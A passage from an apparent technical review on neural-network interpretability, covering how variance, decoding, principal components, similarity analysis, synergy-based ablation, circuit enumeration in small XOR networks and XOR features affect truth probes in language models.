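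To capture the intermediate steps of computing parity, Lampinen and colleagues replaced the parity in the regression with 16 indicator variables, one for each pattern of the four relevant bits. Every function of the four bits is a weighted sum of these indicators, so the regression captures any intermediate step that depends only on those bits. When the network had learned both features together, a large gap between them remained. When it had learned parity first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases there was a slight difference in favor of parity. Lampinen and colleagues concluded that learning order and the variety of possible codes together explain the gap.

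The evidence for learning order is the stronger of the two because the researchers changed the order directly. The variance explained by all 16 patterns overstates the parity's share, since it includes activity that reflects the four bits but plays no part in computing their parity. Even before training, the 16 patterns explained more variance than the copied bit did. Their total is best read as an upper limit on how much activity the parity computation could account for.

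### What principal components leave out

Researchers often plot hidden activity along only its first two principal components. In the two-unit example, the first component is the unit for the copied bit. In the trained network, the first two components both separated the inputs by the copied bit and the parity appeared only in the third, so a plot of the first two would suggest that the network only copies. Adding more copied bits to the task moved the parity to later components: the fourth with two copied bits, the fifth with three and the sixth with four.

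Lampinen and colleagues also removed components from the hidden layer and checked the network's answers. With only the first two components left, one network still copied the bit perfectly, but its parity answers stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. Removing the top components instead reduced accuracy on the copied bit first.

*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) provides a separate test in a recurrent network, whose units feed back to one another. The network had to track its location and stop in the right place for a reward. The researchers clamped individual components and measured the effect on behavior. The first four components were enough to track location, but full performance required 15. The sixth explained only 4.1% of the variance, yet clamping it cut performance by 93% when there was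 no cue. The third seemed to matter only when movement speeds differed from those in training. A component's share of the variance is therefore a poor guide to its importance, even in a network that was not designed to show this.

### Why networks that compute the same thing can look different

Representational similarity analysis compares two systems without matching up their units. For each system, researchers make a table of the distances between its responses to every pair of inputs, then correlate the two tables. Neuroscientists often use this method to compare artificial networks with brains.

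A distance adds up differences across all units, so strongly represented features dominate it. In the two-unit network, the table of squared distances between the four combinations of copied bit and parity has a correlation of 0.99 with the table for a network that only copies the bit, and −0.41 with the table for a network that only computes the parity. If the two features were equally strong, both correlations would be 0.5. The network computes both features perfectly in either case.

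In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found this pattern in trained networks. Networks that output both an easy feature and an XOR closely resembled networks trained on the easy feature. Two networks that had both learned XOR were much less alike than two that had learned the easy feature. The two XOR codes in the table above help explain why XOR networks differ. Like the two families of networks in the previous section, these codes merge different pairs of inputs, and their tables of distances have a correlation of about −0.79.

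In their 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues trained many networks on different pairs of features. Two networks that computed the same pair of parities could look less similar to each other than to a network that only copied bits. The general pattern held with another distance measure and with rank correlations.

Similarity tables can also mislead when no feature is hard. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four ReLU neurons that each respond to directions within half a circle, with preferred directions 90° apart. Rotating all four preferred directions by the same angle still lets a linear readout recover the direction perfectly. But the similarity between the responses to two directions 90° apart varies from 0 to 0.5, depending on the rotation angle.

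This affects how researchers judge models of the brain. They often measure how well a model predicts one person's brain activity, and treat the accuracy of predictions from other people's brains as the upper limit. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) point out that people might compute the same difficult function with incompatible codes. That part of the activity would then count as noise, and a model could reach the limit without computing the function. Their experiments show how this could happen, because networks trained on several easy features matched networks trained on hard features better than the hard-feature networks matched one another. Researchers don't yet know whether brains also favor easy features, since brains may learn by different rules and have to save energy.

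### Transformers, language and images

Lampinen and colleagues repeated the measurements on larger networks and richer tasks. They used transformers with an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the answers one at a time. For images, they used ordinary convolutional networks and ResNets, which have connections that carry activity forward past some layers. The table shows which features explained the most variance.

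| Task | At the end of the encoder, or where the image network pools its features | In the last layer before the output |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, strings of letters | features that involve more letters, though none explained much | simpler features |
| Transformer, nested brackets | how deeply the brackets are nested | the type of the first bracket |
| Transformer, English sentences | sentence structure | which nouns play which roles |
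| Convolutional network, one object | color | color, by less |
| ResNet, one object | shape | shape, by less |
| Both image networks, three objects | properties of one object, over comparisons between the other two | almost no difference |

The letter task included an XOR-like feature, true when all but one letter matched a target, and the parity of the number of matches. Before the output, simpler features mostly explained more variance, as in the small networks. Features that the decoder reported earlier also explained more variance. With the English sentences, features with many possible values, such as which noun is the subject, explained the most variance. Whether that noun was singular or plural explained less, although both are correct answers about the same word.

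The ResNet result is the clearest exception. The network learned color, the easiest feature, first and shape most slowly, but shape dominated its representation. Cutting the possible answers for each property from ten to two weakened this preference. Adding two irrelevant objects to each image reversed it, so that color and texture explained more of the representation than shape did. The direction of the bias therefore depends on details of the task other than how hard each feature is to learn.

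In the small networks, the gap between the copied bit and parity was larger with more layers and smaller starting weights, and somewhat smaller with tanh units than with ReLU units. The effect of tanh fits Alleman and colleagues' finding that representations in tanh networks depend more on the targets. The effect of depth is harder to reconcile with their finding that later layers resembled the targets more, because here both targets are equally simple at the output.

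The gap reversed only under moderate dropout, which switches off random units at each training step. In that setting, Adam and several other common optimizers produced a slight preference for the parity, but only at the very end of training. The copied bit still dominated when accuracy on parity was between 90% and 95%. Plain gradient descent never produced the reversal, and transformers on the sequence tasks kept their preferences under dropout.

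Features present in 10% of the inputs also explained less variance than equally hard features present in half of them. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of training updates that common features receive, but part of the gap would appear even if the network represented both features in the same way. A feature that shifts activity by a fixed amount d and is present in a fraction p of the inputs adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance. The common feature therefore adds 0.25d², nearly three times the 0.09d² added by the rare one.

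### Is variance or decoding the better guide?

Decoding tests whether a linear probe can recover a feature from the hidden activity, however weak the signal is. In speech models, too, a feature can be decodable yet account for little of the activity. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, compared ordinary probes with regressions that reconstruct the hidden activity from features such as speaker identity and speech sounds. They left out one group of features at a time to measure how much worse the reconstruction became. In a model trained to identify speakers, probes could still recover speech sounds from the top layers, but leaving those sounds out of the regression barely worsened the reconstruction.

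Telling whether a network has computed parity at all requires decoding. If parity accounts for only 5% of the variance, it could easily be mistaken for noise, but a probe would still recover it on new inputs. Decoding parity is also stronger evidence of learning than decoding a copied bit. Lampinen and colleagues could decode the copied bit from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, so decoding it after training is not evidence of learning.

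Hermann and Lampinen saw the same asymmetry when two features competed to predict one answer. The XOR of two input bits matched the answer 90% of the time, and the reliability of the easy feature varied. Networks preferred the easy feature even when it matched the answer only 80% of the time. A probe could recover the easy feature even when it was useless for predicting the answer, but could recover the XOR reliably only when the network was using it. Probes with a hidden layer did little better. The difficulty of recovering the XOR depends on the network's size and inputs, however, because a probe can recover the XOR of two bits from a random layer that receives only those bits.

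Variance is the better guide to how easily a signal gets lost or overridden. Lampinen and colleagues subtracted the hidden layer's average activity with a feature absent from its average activity with the feature present, then added multiples of this difference to the layer. They could flip every answer for one feature without changing any answer for the other, unless they made an extremely large change along the parity direction. A much smaller change was enough to flip the parity. Variance also affected later learning. They trained a new classifier on the hidden layer to predict an answer from both features, which were equally reliable. As the features became more reliable, the classifier depended more on the copied bit.

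Neither measure accounts for the output weights, and a larger output weight can make up for weaker activity, as with the rescaled ReLU units in the previous section. *Representation with a capital 'R'* makes a related argument about neuroscience. It distinguishes information that a system only encodes from information that it uses, and proposes modeling the readout explicitly. This is straightforward in Lampinen and colleagues' network, because two outputs can depend on at most two of the 64 directions in the last hidden layer, and those two can be found from the output weights. The rest of that layer's activity doesn't affect the answers, however much variance it explains.

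In brains and large models, researchers rarely know the readout, so they have to intervene. But they usually choose targets by looking for strong signals, which reintroduces the bias. Lampinen and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that a strong intervention along one direction can also mask the contribution of another, so that one mechanism looks like the only one. Their extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a method for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate step is correct, but no simple probe or variance measure would find the features. Such computation is too slow for most practical purposes, which is one reason to expect that brains and trained networks use simpler codes.

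## Removing neurons and counting circuits in small XOR networks

The 1985 XOR network of Rumelhart and colleagues had one hidden unit, so its weights show how it works. Larger networks are harder to understand this way, so researchers often remove parts and check whether the behavior changes. Small XOR networks are useful for testing what such experiments establish, because the experimenter knows the correct function and can try removing every combination of parts.

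In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2024), Proca, Rosas and colleagues ranked hidden units by how much information they carry jointly with other units, then removed them in that order. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues listed every part of a small XOR network that can solve the task on its own.

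### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is the number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. In 2010 Williams and Beer proposed dividing the information that several sources give about a target into three kinds, a method known as partial information decomposition:

- Unique information comes from one source only.
- Redundant information comes from each source separately, so either one would do.
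- Synergistic information comes only from the sources taken together.

For two sources X₁ and X₂, with R for redundant, U₁ and U₂ for unique and S for synergistic information, Proca and colleagues give these equations:

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

If none of the four quantities can be negative, the equations have a single solution for COPY and for XOR, but not for AND. These are the values in bits when the input patterns are equally frequent:

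| Function | I(X₁; Y) | I(X₂; Y) | I(X₁, X₂; Y) | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, from x₁ | 0 |
| AND | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0 to 0.31 | 0 to 0.31 from each | 0.19 to 0.50 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For XOR, the redundancy R and the unique information U₁ and U₂ must all be zero, so the whole bit is synergy (S). For AND, we can conclude from the equations only that S is 0.19 bits more than R.

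### Why there is no agreed measure of synergy

There are three equations and four unknowns, so a researcher has to add a definition of one of the unknowns. No definition is generally accepted. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025), which also uses XOR to explain synergy, describes the concept as intuitive but hard to formalize, and proposes its own measure.

Proca and colleagues used two existing definitions of redundancy, R. I_MMI sets R to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). Synergy is then the joint information minus the larger of these two values, which gives 0.50 bits for AND. I_min makes the same comparison separately for each value of the target and averages the results. The two definitions gave consistent results throughout, with slightly higher synergy under I_MMI.

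That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both definitions have the same odd consequence. Suppose the target is an exact copy of two independent bits, one from each source. Nothing combines the bits, so the natural count is one unique bit from each source. But each source gives 1 bit about the target and the two together give 2, so I_MMI counts one redundant bit and one synergistic bit, as does I_min. Proca and colleagues treated the joint activity of the whole next layer as the target, so two hidden units that merely pass different signals forward can appear synergistic.

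The number of terms also grows very quickly, from 4 with two sources to 18 with three and 7,579 with five. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes the full decomposition as intractable for six or more variables. For layers of ten units, Proca and colleagues calculated synergy for pairs of units and averaged over the pairs. They expressed synergy as a share of the total mutual information.

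### Removing the most synergistic units first

Proca and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of ten ReLU units on COPY and XOR. Dropout switched off each unit with a probability of 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. It increased the share of redundant information in the hidden layers for both tasks. This makes sense, since a network that may lose any unit at any step does better if several units carry the same signal. In the COPY networks, dropout also reduced the hidden units' information about the irrelevant second input. The XOR networks kept information about both inputs because the task requires both.

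After training, the researchers averaged each unit's synergy with every other unit in its layer. They then set unit outputs to zero one after another in each layer, without retraining, and measured performance as they went. In some runs they started with the most synergistic units and in others with the least.

The XOR networks failed quickly when the most synergistic units were removed first, but held up much better when the least synergistic were removed first. Networks trained with dropout could lose more of their least synergistic units without harm, but the XOR networks still failed quickly without the most synergistic ones. COPY networks trained with dropout could lose over half their units before performance suffered. The results were similar with 20 units per layer.

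Removing neurons in order of synergy gives better evidence than a linear probe that a network uses its joint signals, but the result partly follows from the choice of order. Under I_MMI, the synergy of two units equals the information about the next layer that is lost by removing one of them, whichever loses less. Removing a unit with high average synergy therefore loses a lot of information, almost by definition. A fairer test would also remove units in order of how much information each carries alone, and check whether the XOR networks fail sooner when units are removed in order of synergy.

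Comparing the tasks is more informative than comparing the removal orders, because the researchers ranked the units the same way for both tasks. The XOR networks remained fragile after dropout but the COPY networks did not, as one would expect if XOR needs several units to work together.

### Setting a unit to zero can mislead

Setting a unit to zero removes its usual level of activity as well as the information it carries. A unit that always outputs 2.5, for example, works like a bias for the next layer. Removing it could make the network's answers wrong even though it carries no information about the input.

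Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on choosing which of two cities is a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activity with their activity from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because it was nearly the same for every question. Yavuz found no evidence that these neurons carried information about the particular country, even though they affected the answer.

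Ranking units by synergy partly protects Proca and colleagues' results from this problem. A unit with constant output has no mutual information with anything, so its synergy is zero and it would be among the first removed in the order that starts with the least synergistic units. The XOR networks still performed fairly well when units were removed in that order. The problem could still arise with a unit whose average output is high but varies only a little. Replacing each unit's output with its value for another of the four input patterns would separate the two effects, because it removes the information but keeps the usual level of activity.

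### Synergy depends on the chosen sources and target

The inputs of XOR give one bit of synergy about the answer, but the hidden units of a trained network may give less. In the first section's network, which has a NAND unit and an OR unit, each hidden unit alone gives 0.31 bits about the answer, so the synergy between them is between 0.38 and 0.69 bits, depending on how synergy is defined. If a single hidden unit computed XOR, that unit would give the whole bit and there would be no synergy.

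Proca and colleagues found that synergy was highest between the input and the first hidden layer, which fits this explanation. But the same was true in their COPY networks, so XOR can't fully explain the result. They also describe their comparison of layers as preliminary.

The dependence on sources and targets also matters for their prediction that neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity in the brain will turn out to be synergistic. In the monkeys studied by Wójcik and colleagues, the prefrontal neurons that came to signal XOR had nonlinear mixed selectivity. Yet an observer can learn about the coming reward from a single neuron that responds to XOR. So whether the prediction holds depends on what the information is about.

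In a separate experiment, Proca and colleagues trained simulated agents in a three-dimensional environment to compute XOR and parity by trial and error. Each agent stood on a platform surrounded by barriers. Each barrier was either a wall or a cardboard box, which gave one input bit, and the reward was in front of or behind the agent depending on the parity of the bits. Synergy rose when agents that had learned XOR of two barriers went on to parity of three, although they didn't learn the new task perfectly. It did not rise when the platform became longer and the rule stayed the same.

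This result suggests that synergy increases because the network integrates another source, rather than because it learns another task. But the researchers measured synergy in pairs, and any two of the three bits give no information about the parity of all three. The increase must therefore come from other signals in the network, possibly partial results such as the XOR of two bits, so the measure reflects the computation of three-bit parity only indirectly.

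### Listing every circuit in an XOR network

Removing units in a fixed order tests only a few subsets of a network. Méloux and colleagues tested every subset of the connections in a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output. The network has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 subsets, few enough for a computer to check.

They wanted to know whether mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, gives a unique explanation. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux and colleagues asked whether explanations of a network are identifiable in the same sense. They used three notions:

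- A perfect circuit is a subset of the units and connections that gives the network's answer for every input when everything else is gone.
- A consistent interpretation of a circuit assigns each unit a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and a rule for reading the unit's activity as 0 or 1. For every input, each unit's value must be the one that its gate gives for the values of the units feeding it.
- An algorithm is causally aligned with a network if each of its intermediate values corresponds to some part of the network's activity, and changing that activity has the same effect as changing the value in the algorithm.

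To test causal alignment, an experimenter replaces some of a network's activity on one input with its activity on another. Suppose the proposed algorithm computes x₁ OR x₂ and x₁ AND x₂, and answers 1 when the OR is true and the AND is false. The experimenter runs the network on (1, 1), then replaces the activity that supposedly represents the AND with the corresponding activity from (0, 0). In the algorithm, the OR is still true but the AND is now false, so the answer should change from 0 to 1. Neither input alone gives 1, so this test is much harder to pass than answering all four inputs correctly.

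The XOR network had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. Starting from the algorithms instead, Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect mappings between the network and two candidate algorithms, so neither method gave a single explanation.

### How one network can contain several XOR circuits

A smaller example shows where such numbers come from. Suppose that a network has four hidden units, which detect OR, AND, "only x₁ is on" and "only x₂ is on". The output unit adds the OR unit and the two "only" units, subtracts the AND unit, and answers 1 if the total is above ½. The network uses two methods for XOR at once, the two that the previous section described. Of the 16 subsets of hidden units, six give the right answers:

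| Hidden units kept | Total for (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| OR, AND, only x₁ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| OR, AND, only x₂ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| OR, AND | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND, only x₁, only x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Only x₁, only x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The OR and AND units form one complete circuit and the two "only" units form another, with no unit in common.

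This network also shows how removing one unit at a time can mislead. Without the AND unit, the total for (1, 1) is 1 and the answer is wrong, so the AND unit looks essential. Removing the OR unit as well brings the total back to 0 and corrects the answer, because the network needs the AND unit only to cancel the OR unit. Removing any one of the other three units has no effect, but removing all three stops the network from computing XOR.

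The number of interpretations grows for a different reason, which is that more than one logic function can describe the same unit. In the network with a NAND unit and an OR unit, the output unit computes AND of the two. But the hidden units are never both off, so only three of the four combinations occur. On those three, the negation of XOR gives the same answers as AND, so the network's behavior on the four inputs fits both descriptions equally well. The network that Méloux and colleagues studied has seven units after the inputs. If each had two or three possible descriptions that could vary independently, a circuit that used all seven would have between 128 and 2,187 interpretations.

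### Larger networks and more gates

The number of explanations grows rapidly with network size. Méloux and colleagues found that the median rose from 38 in their smallest networks to 910,000 in their largest by one count, and from 8 to 3,700 by another. The number of possible subsets of connections grows even faster, from 1,024 in a network with two hidden layers of two units to about 268 million in one with two hidden layers of four.

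The counts fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several gates at once, because a network that has more to compute has fewer parts it can do without. In the four-unit example, suppose that a second output gives x₁ OR x₂ by copying the OR unit. A circuit must now include the OR unit to get both outputs right, which leaves four of the six circuits. Only one of these, made up of the OR and AND units, has no unit that can be removed.

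*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up at a 2026 conference, also trained small networks on Boolean tasks. Wider hidden layers again led to many more equivalent circuits, and simpler tasks led to more redundant ones. Training methods that push a network to use fewer connections were only weakly linked to uniqueness. XOR of two bits in a network with spare units is therefore close to the worst case for uniqueness, so the count of 85 circuits shouldn't be taken as typical of networks with harder tasks or fewer spare units.

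### Would other criteria change the count?

These numbers depend on the rules for counting circuits. In the four-unit network, six circuits give the right answers. If a circuit may not contain spare units, two remain. If a circuit must also reproduce the totals of the full network, only the full network qualifies, so the explanation is unique but no simpler than the network itself.

Some researchers have proposed stricter criteria. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses software that can prove properties of networks to find circuits that agree with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs, rather than at a few test points. This would exclude circuits that only happen to match at the four corners of the XOR square. The strictest of the paper's four grades of minimality requires that no circuit with fewer parts would work, but in the four-unit network this still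 leaves two circuits with two units each. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, an essay in a series on small logic-gate networks, reports that counterfactual tests narrowed the candidates further than observing outputs or simple interventions had, but still didn't determine which connections belonged to the circuit.

Looser criteria allow even more mappings. Researchers usually look for an algorithm's intermediate values in groups of units or in linear combinations of units. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if the mapping between them can be any invertible function. In one experiment, language models with random weights passed every swapping test for an algorithm they could not carry out. The 159 mappings are therefore informative only because Méloux and colleagues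 restricted which mappings they allowed.

The exact numbers therefore depend on the criteria, but the main finding holds over a useful range of criteria. Criteria strict enough to leave only one circuit may rule out any simplification, while very loose criteria accept every algorithm.

Another reply, which Méloux and colleagues discuss themselves, is that an explanation need not be unique. Someone who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that does so reliably, but someone who wants to know how the network computes XOR has a problem if "OR but not AND" and "exactly one alone" fit equally well. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, instead define when two models share an interpretation. Treating equivalent explanations as one would remove the copies that differ only in redundant parts, but it should not merge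 two different ways to compute XOR.

A second paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), warns that standard methods can produce plausible explanations where there is nothing to explain. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which routine analysis seemed to show a dead salmon's brain responding to pictures of people. To guard against this with XOR, researchers can run the same circuit search on an untrained network, because a search that is allowed to adjust the readout could find XOR "circuits" even among random hidden units.

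### Do language models have the same problem?

Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, so they use search programs that return one at a time. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, presented at a 2026 conference, steered these searches toward different circuits and found ones that performed a task well but shared few parts. One had only three connections, none of them indispensable.

Yavuz took a middle course by choosing 12 neurons and testing all 4,096 subsets of them. Each question needed two steps, such as from The Lion King to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Copying in the 12 neurons' activity from the question about the first step made the model rank the intermediate answer, Simba, above the correct one, Scar. This worked in 28 of 32 cases across three small models, and often a few neurons were enough. In 17 of the 28, two groups with no neurons in common could each produce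 the change. These groups correspond to the two separate circuits in the four-unit network, though Yavuz identified them from how the models ranked the answers, not from the text they generated.

Researchers still dispute whether different circuits mean different computations. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five openly available language models in the Pythia family. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, and the researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits differed in structure, but the connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests could detect real differences, as they did in small models that the researchers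 had trained to follow two different rules.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached the opposite conclusion with another model, GPT-2 small, on the task of identifying which person in a sentence receives something. Mahale varied seven choices in the analysis, such as how to remove a component and how to score the result, using only settings from published software. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about which layers performed the task and how many components took part. The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs of settings, and of the two most common statements, one attributed the task to early layers and the other to late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Their behavior was also almost unrelated, so they were not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

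Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method and varied the inputs, while Mahale varied the method. Mahale also kept many circuits that may be poor explanations. Just over half of these circuits came from a scoring rule that rejected almost nothing, while the other three rules rejected between 63% and 78% of candidates. In the XOR network, all 85 circuits gave the right answer to every input. Repeating Mahale's comparison with only the circuits that closely reproduce the model's answers would show how much of the disagreement comes from inaccurate circuits and how much from the model having several ways to do the task.

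## XORs of unrelated features inside a language model

A language model's activations may also contain XORs that, unlike the circuits in the previous section, serve no apparent purpose. Researchers came across these XORs while debating truth probes, which are meant to recover what a model represents as true even when its answers differ.

### A truth probe that detects a random word

Most truth probes learn from statements that people have labeled true or false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed a method without labels, called contrast-consistent search. For each question, such as whether cats are mammals, the researcher makes one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No". A linear probe converts the model's activity on each text into a probability, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training lowers this loss, summed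 over the questions:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second keeps the probe from assigning a probability of ½ to every statement. The method assumes that few features other than truth behave this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe based on any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss, zero, whether or not the property has anything to do with truth. If h is 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the others, the probe outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text, which is the XOR of h and "the text ends in No".

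Their second theorem uses XOR to turn any probe into a probe for an arbitrary property. Wherever the original probe's answer to a question differs from the desired one, the new probe replaces each probability p with 1 − p. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, they become 0.1 and 0.8, and the first term of the loss is 0.01 either way. The second term would change from 0.04 to 0.01, so the theorem uses a corrected loss that treats high and low probabilities alike.

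These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Each text contained a movie review and a statement that its sentiment was positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the rest. The probes then identified the sentiment 50% of the time, no better than chance. In many of the 50 training runs, the probes instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the text mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes learned her opinion.

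### Why the banana probe needs an XOR

Both texts in a pair end in the same added word, so a probe for "Banana" alone would give the same output for both and have a high loss. To get a low loss, the probe must detect the XOR of "Banana" and the text's label, positive or negative. A linear probe cannot compute an XOR from separate inputs, so Chinchilla's activations must already have contained it.

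Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, thought it implausible that the model linearly represented an XOR of unrelated features, because it had no obvious use for one. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that the model did. He guessed that XORs of features might be common in neural networks, but did not claim that they exist for every pair of features.

The way the method prepares the data also favors the XOR. Before training the probe, researchers split the texts into positive and negative groups and subtract each group's average activity from the activity of its texts. Suppose the activity has one direction for the added word (b = ±1), one for the label (s = ±1) and one for their XOR (the product bs). The subtraction removes the label direction, because s is constant within each group, but leaves the XOR direction, because b, and therefore bs, averages to zero within each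 group.

### Alice, Bob and the word "not"

In January 2024, Marks set out to refute the stronger claim that whenever a model linearly represents two features, it also represents their XOR. Here "represents" means only that a linear probe can recover the feature, whether or not the model uses it. The data were about 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and their 1,500 negations. Marks put the name Alice in front of half the statements and their negations, and Bob in front of the rest:

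| Name in front | Statement | Contains "not" | True | Alice XOR "not" | "Not" XOR true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | The city of Calgary is in Canada. | no | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | The city of Chicago is not in the United States. | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| Alice | The city of Tijuana is in the United Arab Emirates. | no | no | 1 | 0 |
| Alice | The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela. | yes | yes | 0 | 0 |

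Marks ran the statements through LLaMA-2-13B, an openly available model from Meta, and recorded the activity at layer 14 on the period ending each statement. Each recording has 5,120 values, more than the roughly 2,400 training statements, so a probe could have fitted any labels on the training set. The relevant measure is therefore its accuracy on the remaining 600 statements.

The probes recovered the XORs on those statements with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, including the XOR of "Alice" and "not", which has no natural meaning. After the averages of the negated and unnegated statements were subtracted separately, the probes could no longer read "not", but they could still read its XORs with the name and with truth. The results were similar when the names came last, and when random text ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

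As a control, Marks shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, which destroys what the model learned but keeps many of the weights' statistical properties. Probes could still recover the name and the word "not", since a given word always enters the network as the same list of numbers. The probe for their XOR did no better than 75%, which a probe can reach by detecting "Alice" or "not" (or both), even if the network doesn't combine the two features. So the XOR in the trained model appears to depend on training.

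The random layers discussed earlier supported XOR, so a shuffled language model could in principle pass this test too. Another researcher passed random inputs through ten layers of random ReLU units, with connections that also carried each layer's input forward. XORs were readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature, so whether a random network passes may depend on how redundantly it carries the features.

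Some of the probes on the shuffled model scored below 50%, which points to a flaw in the test. If the data contain five true and five false statements about India, a random split that puts more of the true ones in training leaves more of the false ones for testing. A probe that learns "India means true" will then be wrong on most of the test statements about India. Thornton's parity networks did worse than chance on a missing pattern for much the same reason. Marks later repeated the probing with 10,000 inputs as a check.

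Other models gave weaker results. In a preliminary experiment on a different model, one researcher added the name Alice or Bob to the start of 100,000 Amazon reviews. Probes for the name and for the review's sentiment exceeded 90% accuracy, but the XOR probe's accuracy varied by layer and never exceeded 75%. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, other researchers found that an XOR probe beat 75% only in the last layer and at training step 16,000. Marks's experiments are good evidence that LLaMA-2-13B represents some XORs that it has no obvious use for, but these results count against the claim that language models represent the XOR of every pair of features.

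### How XORs could break a probe

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for feature a on data in which an unrelated feature b is always false. In these data, a XOR b always equals a, so the probe learns a mix of the two. If the directions for a and a XOR b are equally strong, the probe's accuracy falls to 50% when b is true, as with the color readout trained on squares and tested on diamonds.

Marks argued that any systematic difference between training and test data would therefore ruin a probe. With many unrelated features, however, the conclusion depends on which XORs the model represents. Suppose that five unrelated features are constant during training and that one of them changes in the test. The probe's margin is the distance between its average outputs for the two answers, here with all directions perpendicular and equally noisy:

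| XORs that involve a | Directions that track a in training | Margin left after one feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% |
| With one other feature at a time, as strong as a | 6 | 67% |
| With every combination of the five, as strong as a | 32 | 0% |
| With every combination, 0.3 times as strong for each added feature | 32 | 83% |

In the second row, five directions still point the right way and one points the wrong way, which leaves 4/6 of the margin. In the third row, the 16 combinations that include the changed feature exactly cancel the other 16, which leaves no margin. A probe fails completely after one small change only if the model represents all the higher-order XORs about as strongly as the feature itself.

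Marks's own probes often transferred. One trained to recognize true statements after "Alice" also worked after "Bob", but one trained on statements without "not" did much worse on negated ones. The strength of the XORs could explain this, because a probe gives little weight to an XOR direction with little variance. When Marks plotted the activity along its principal components, "not" varied along the first and the name along the third, while their XOR was visible only from about the sixth on.

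### Why would a model contain XORs that it does not need?

One explanation is that the model computes many other features that happen to correlate with the XOR. For example, a model might combine the first name Michael and the last name Jordan to represent the basketball player. Many useful combinations like this could each correlate weakly with an unrelated XOR. If the average value of each such feature differs by 0.3 standard deviations between the two XOR answers, one feature identifies the answer about 56% of the time. A probe that adds up 100 of them with independent noise is right about 93% of the time, and one that adds up 400 is right about 99.9% of the time. Marks considered this the most likely explanation but was not satisfied with it, because it requires either many suitable features or a few that separate the two answers very clearly.

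A second explanation is interference, in which the model computes one feature slightly differently when another is present. An attention head copies information from earlier words in shares that add up to 1, so a larger share for one word leaves less for the others. Suppose a head gives the name (Alice or Bob) a score of 2 and ten other words a score of 0. The standard formula (the exponential of a word's score divided by the sum of the exponentials) gives the name a share of 0.42. If the sentence also contains "not", with a score of 2, the name's share falls to 0.30. The head's output therefore differs less between Alice and Bob when "not" is present, which is an interaction between the two features. A probe can read the name from another head and subtract it, leaving a weak XOR signal.

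Interference should also occur in small models, so the mostly negative result in Pythia-70M is some evidence against it as a general explanation. One could test it directly by turning off the heads that carry both features and checking whether the XOR disappears while the name and "not" remain readable.

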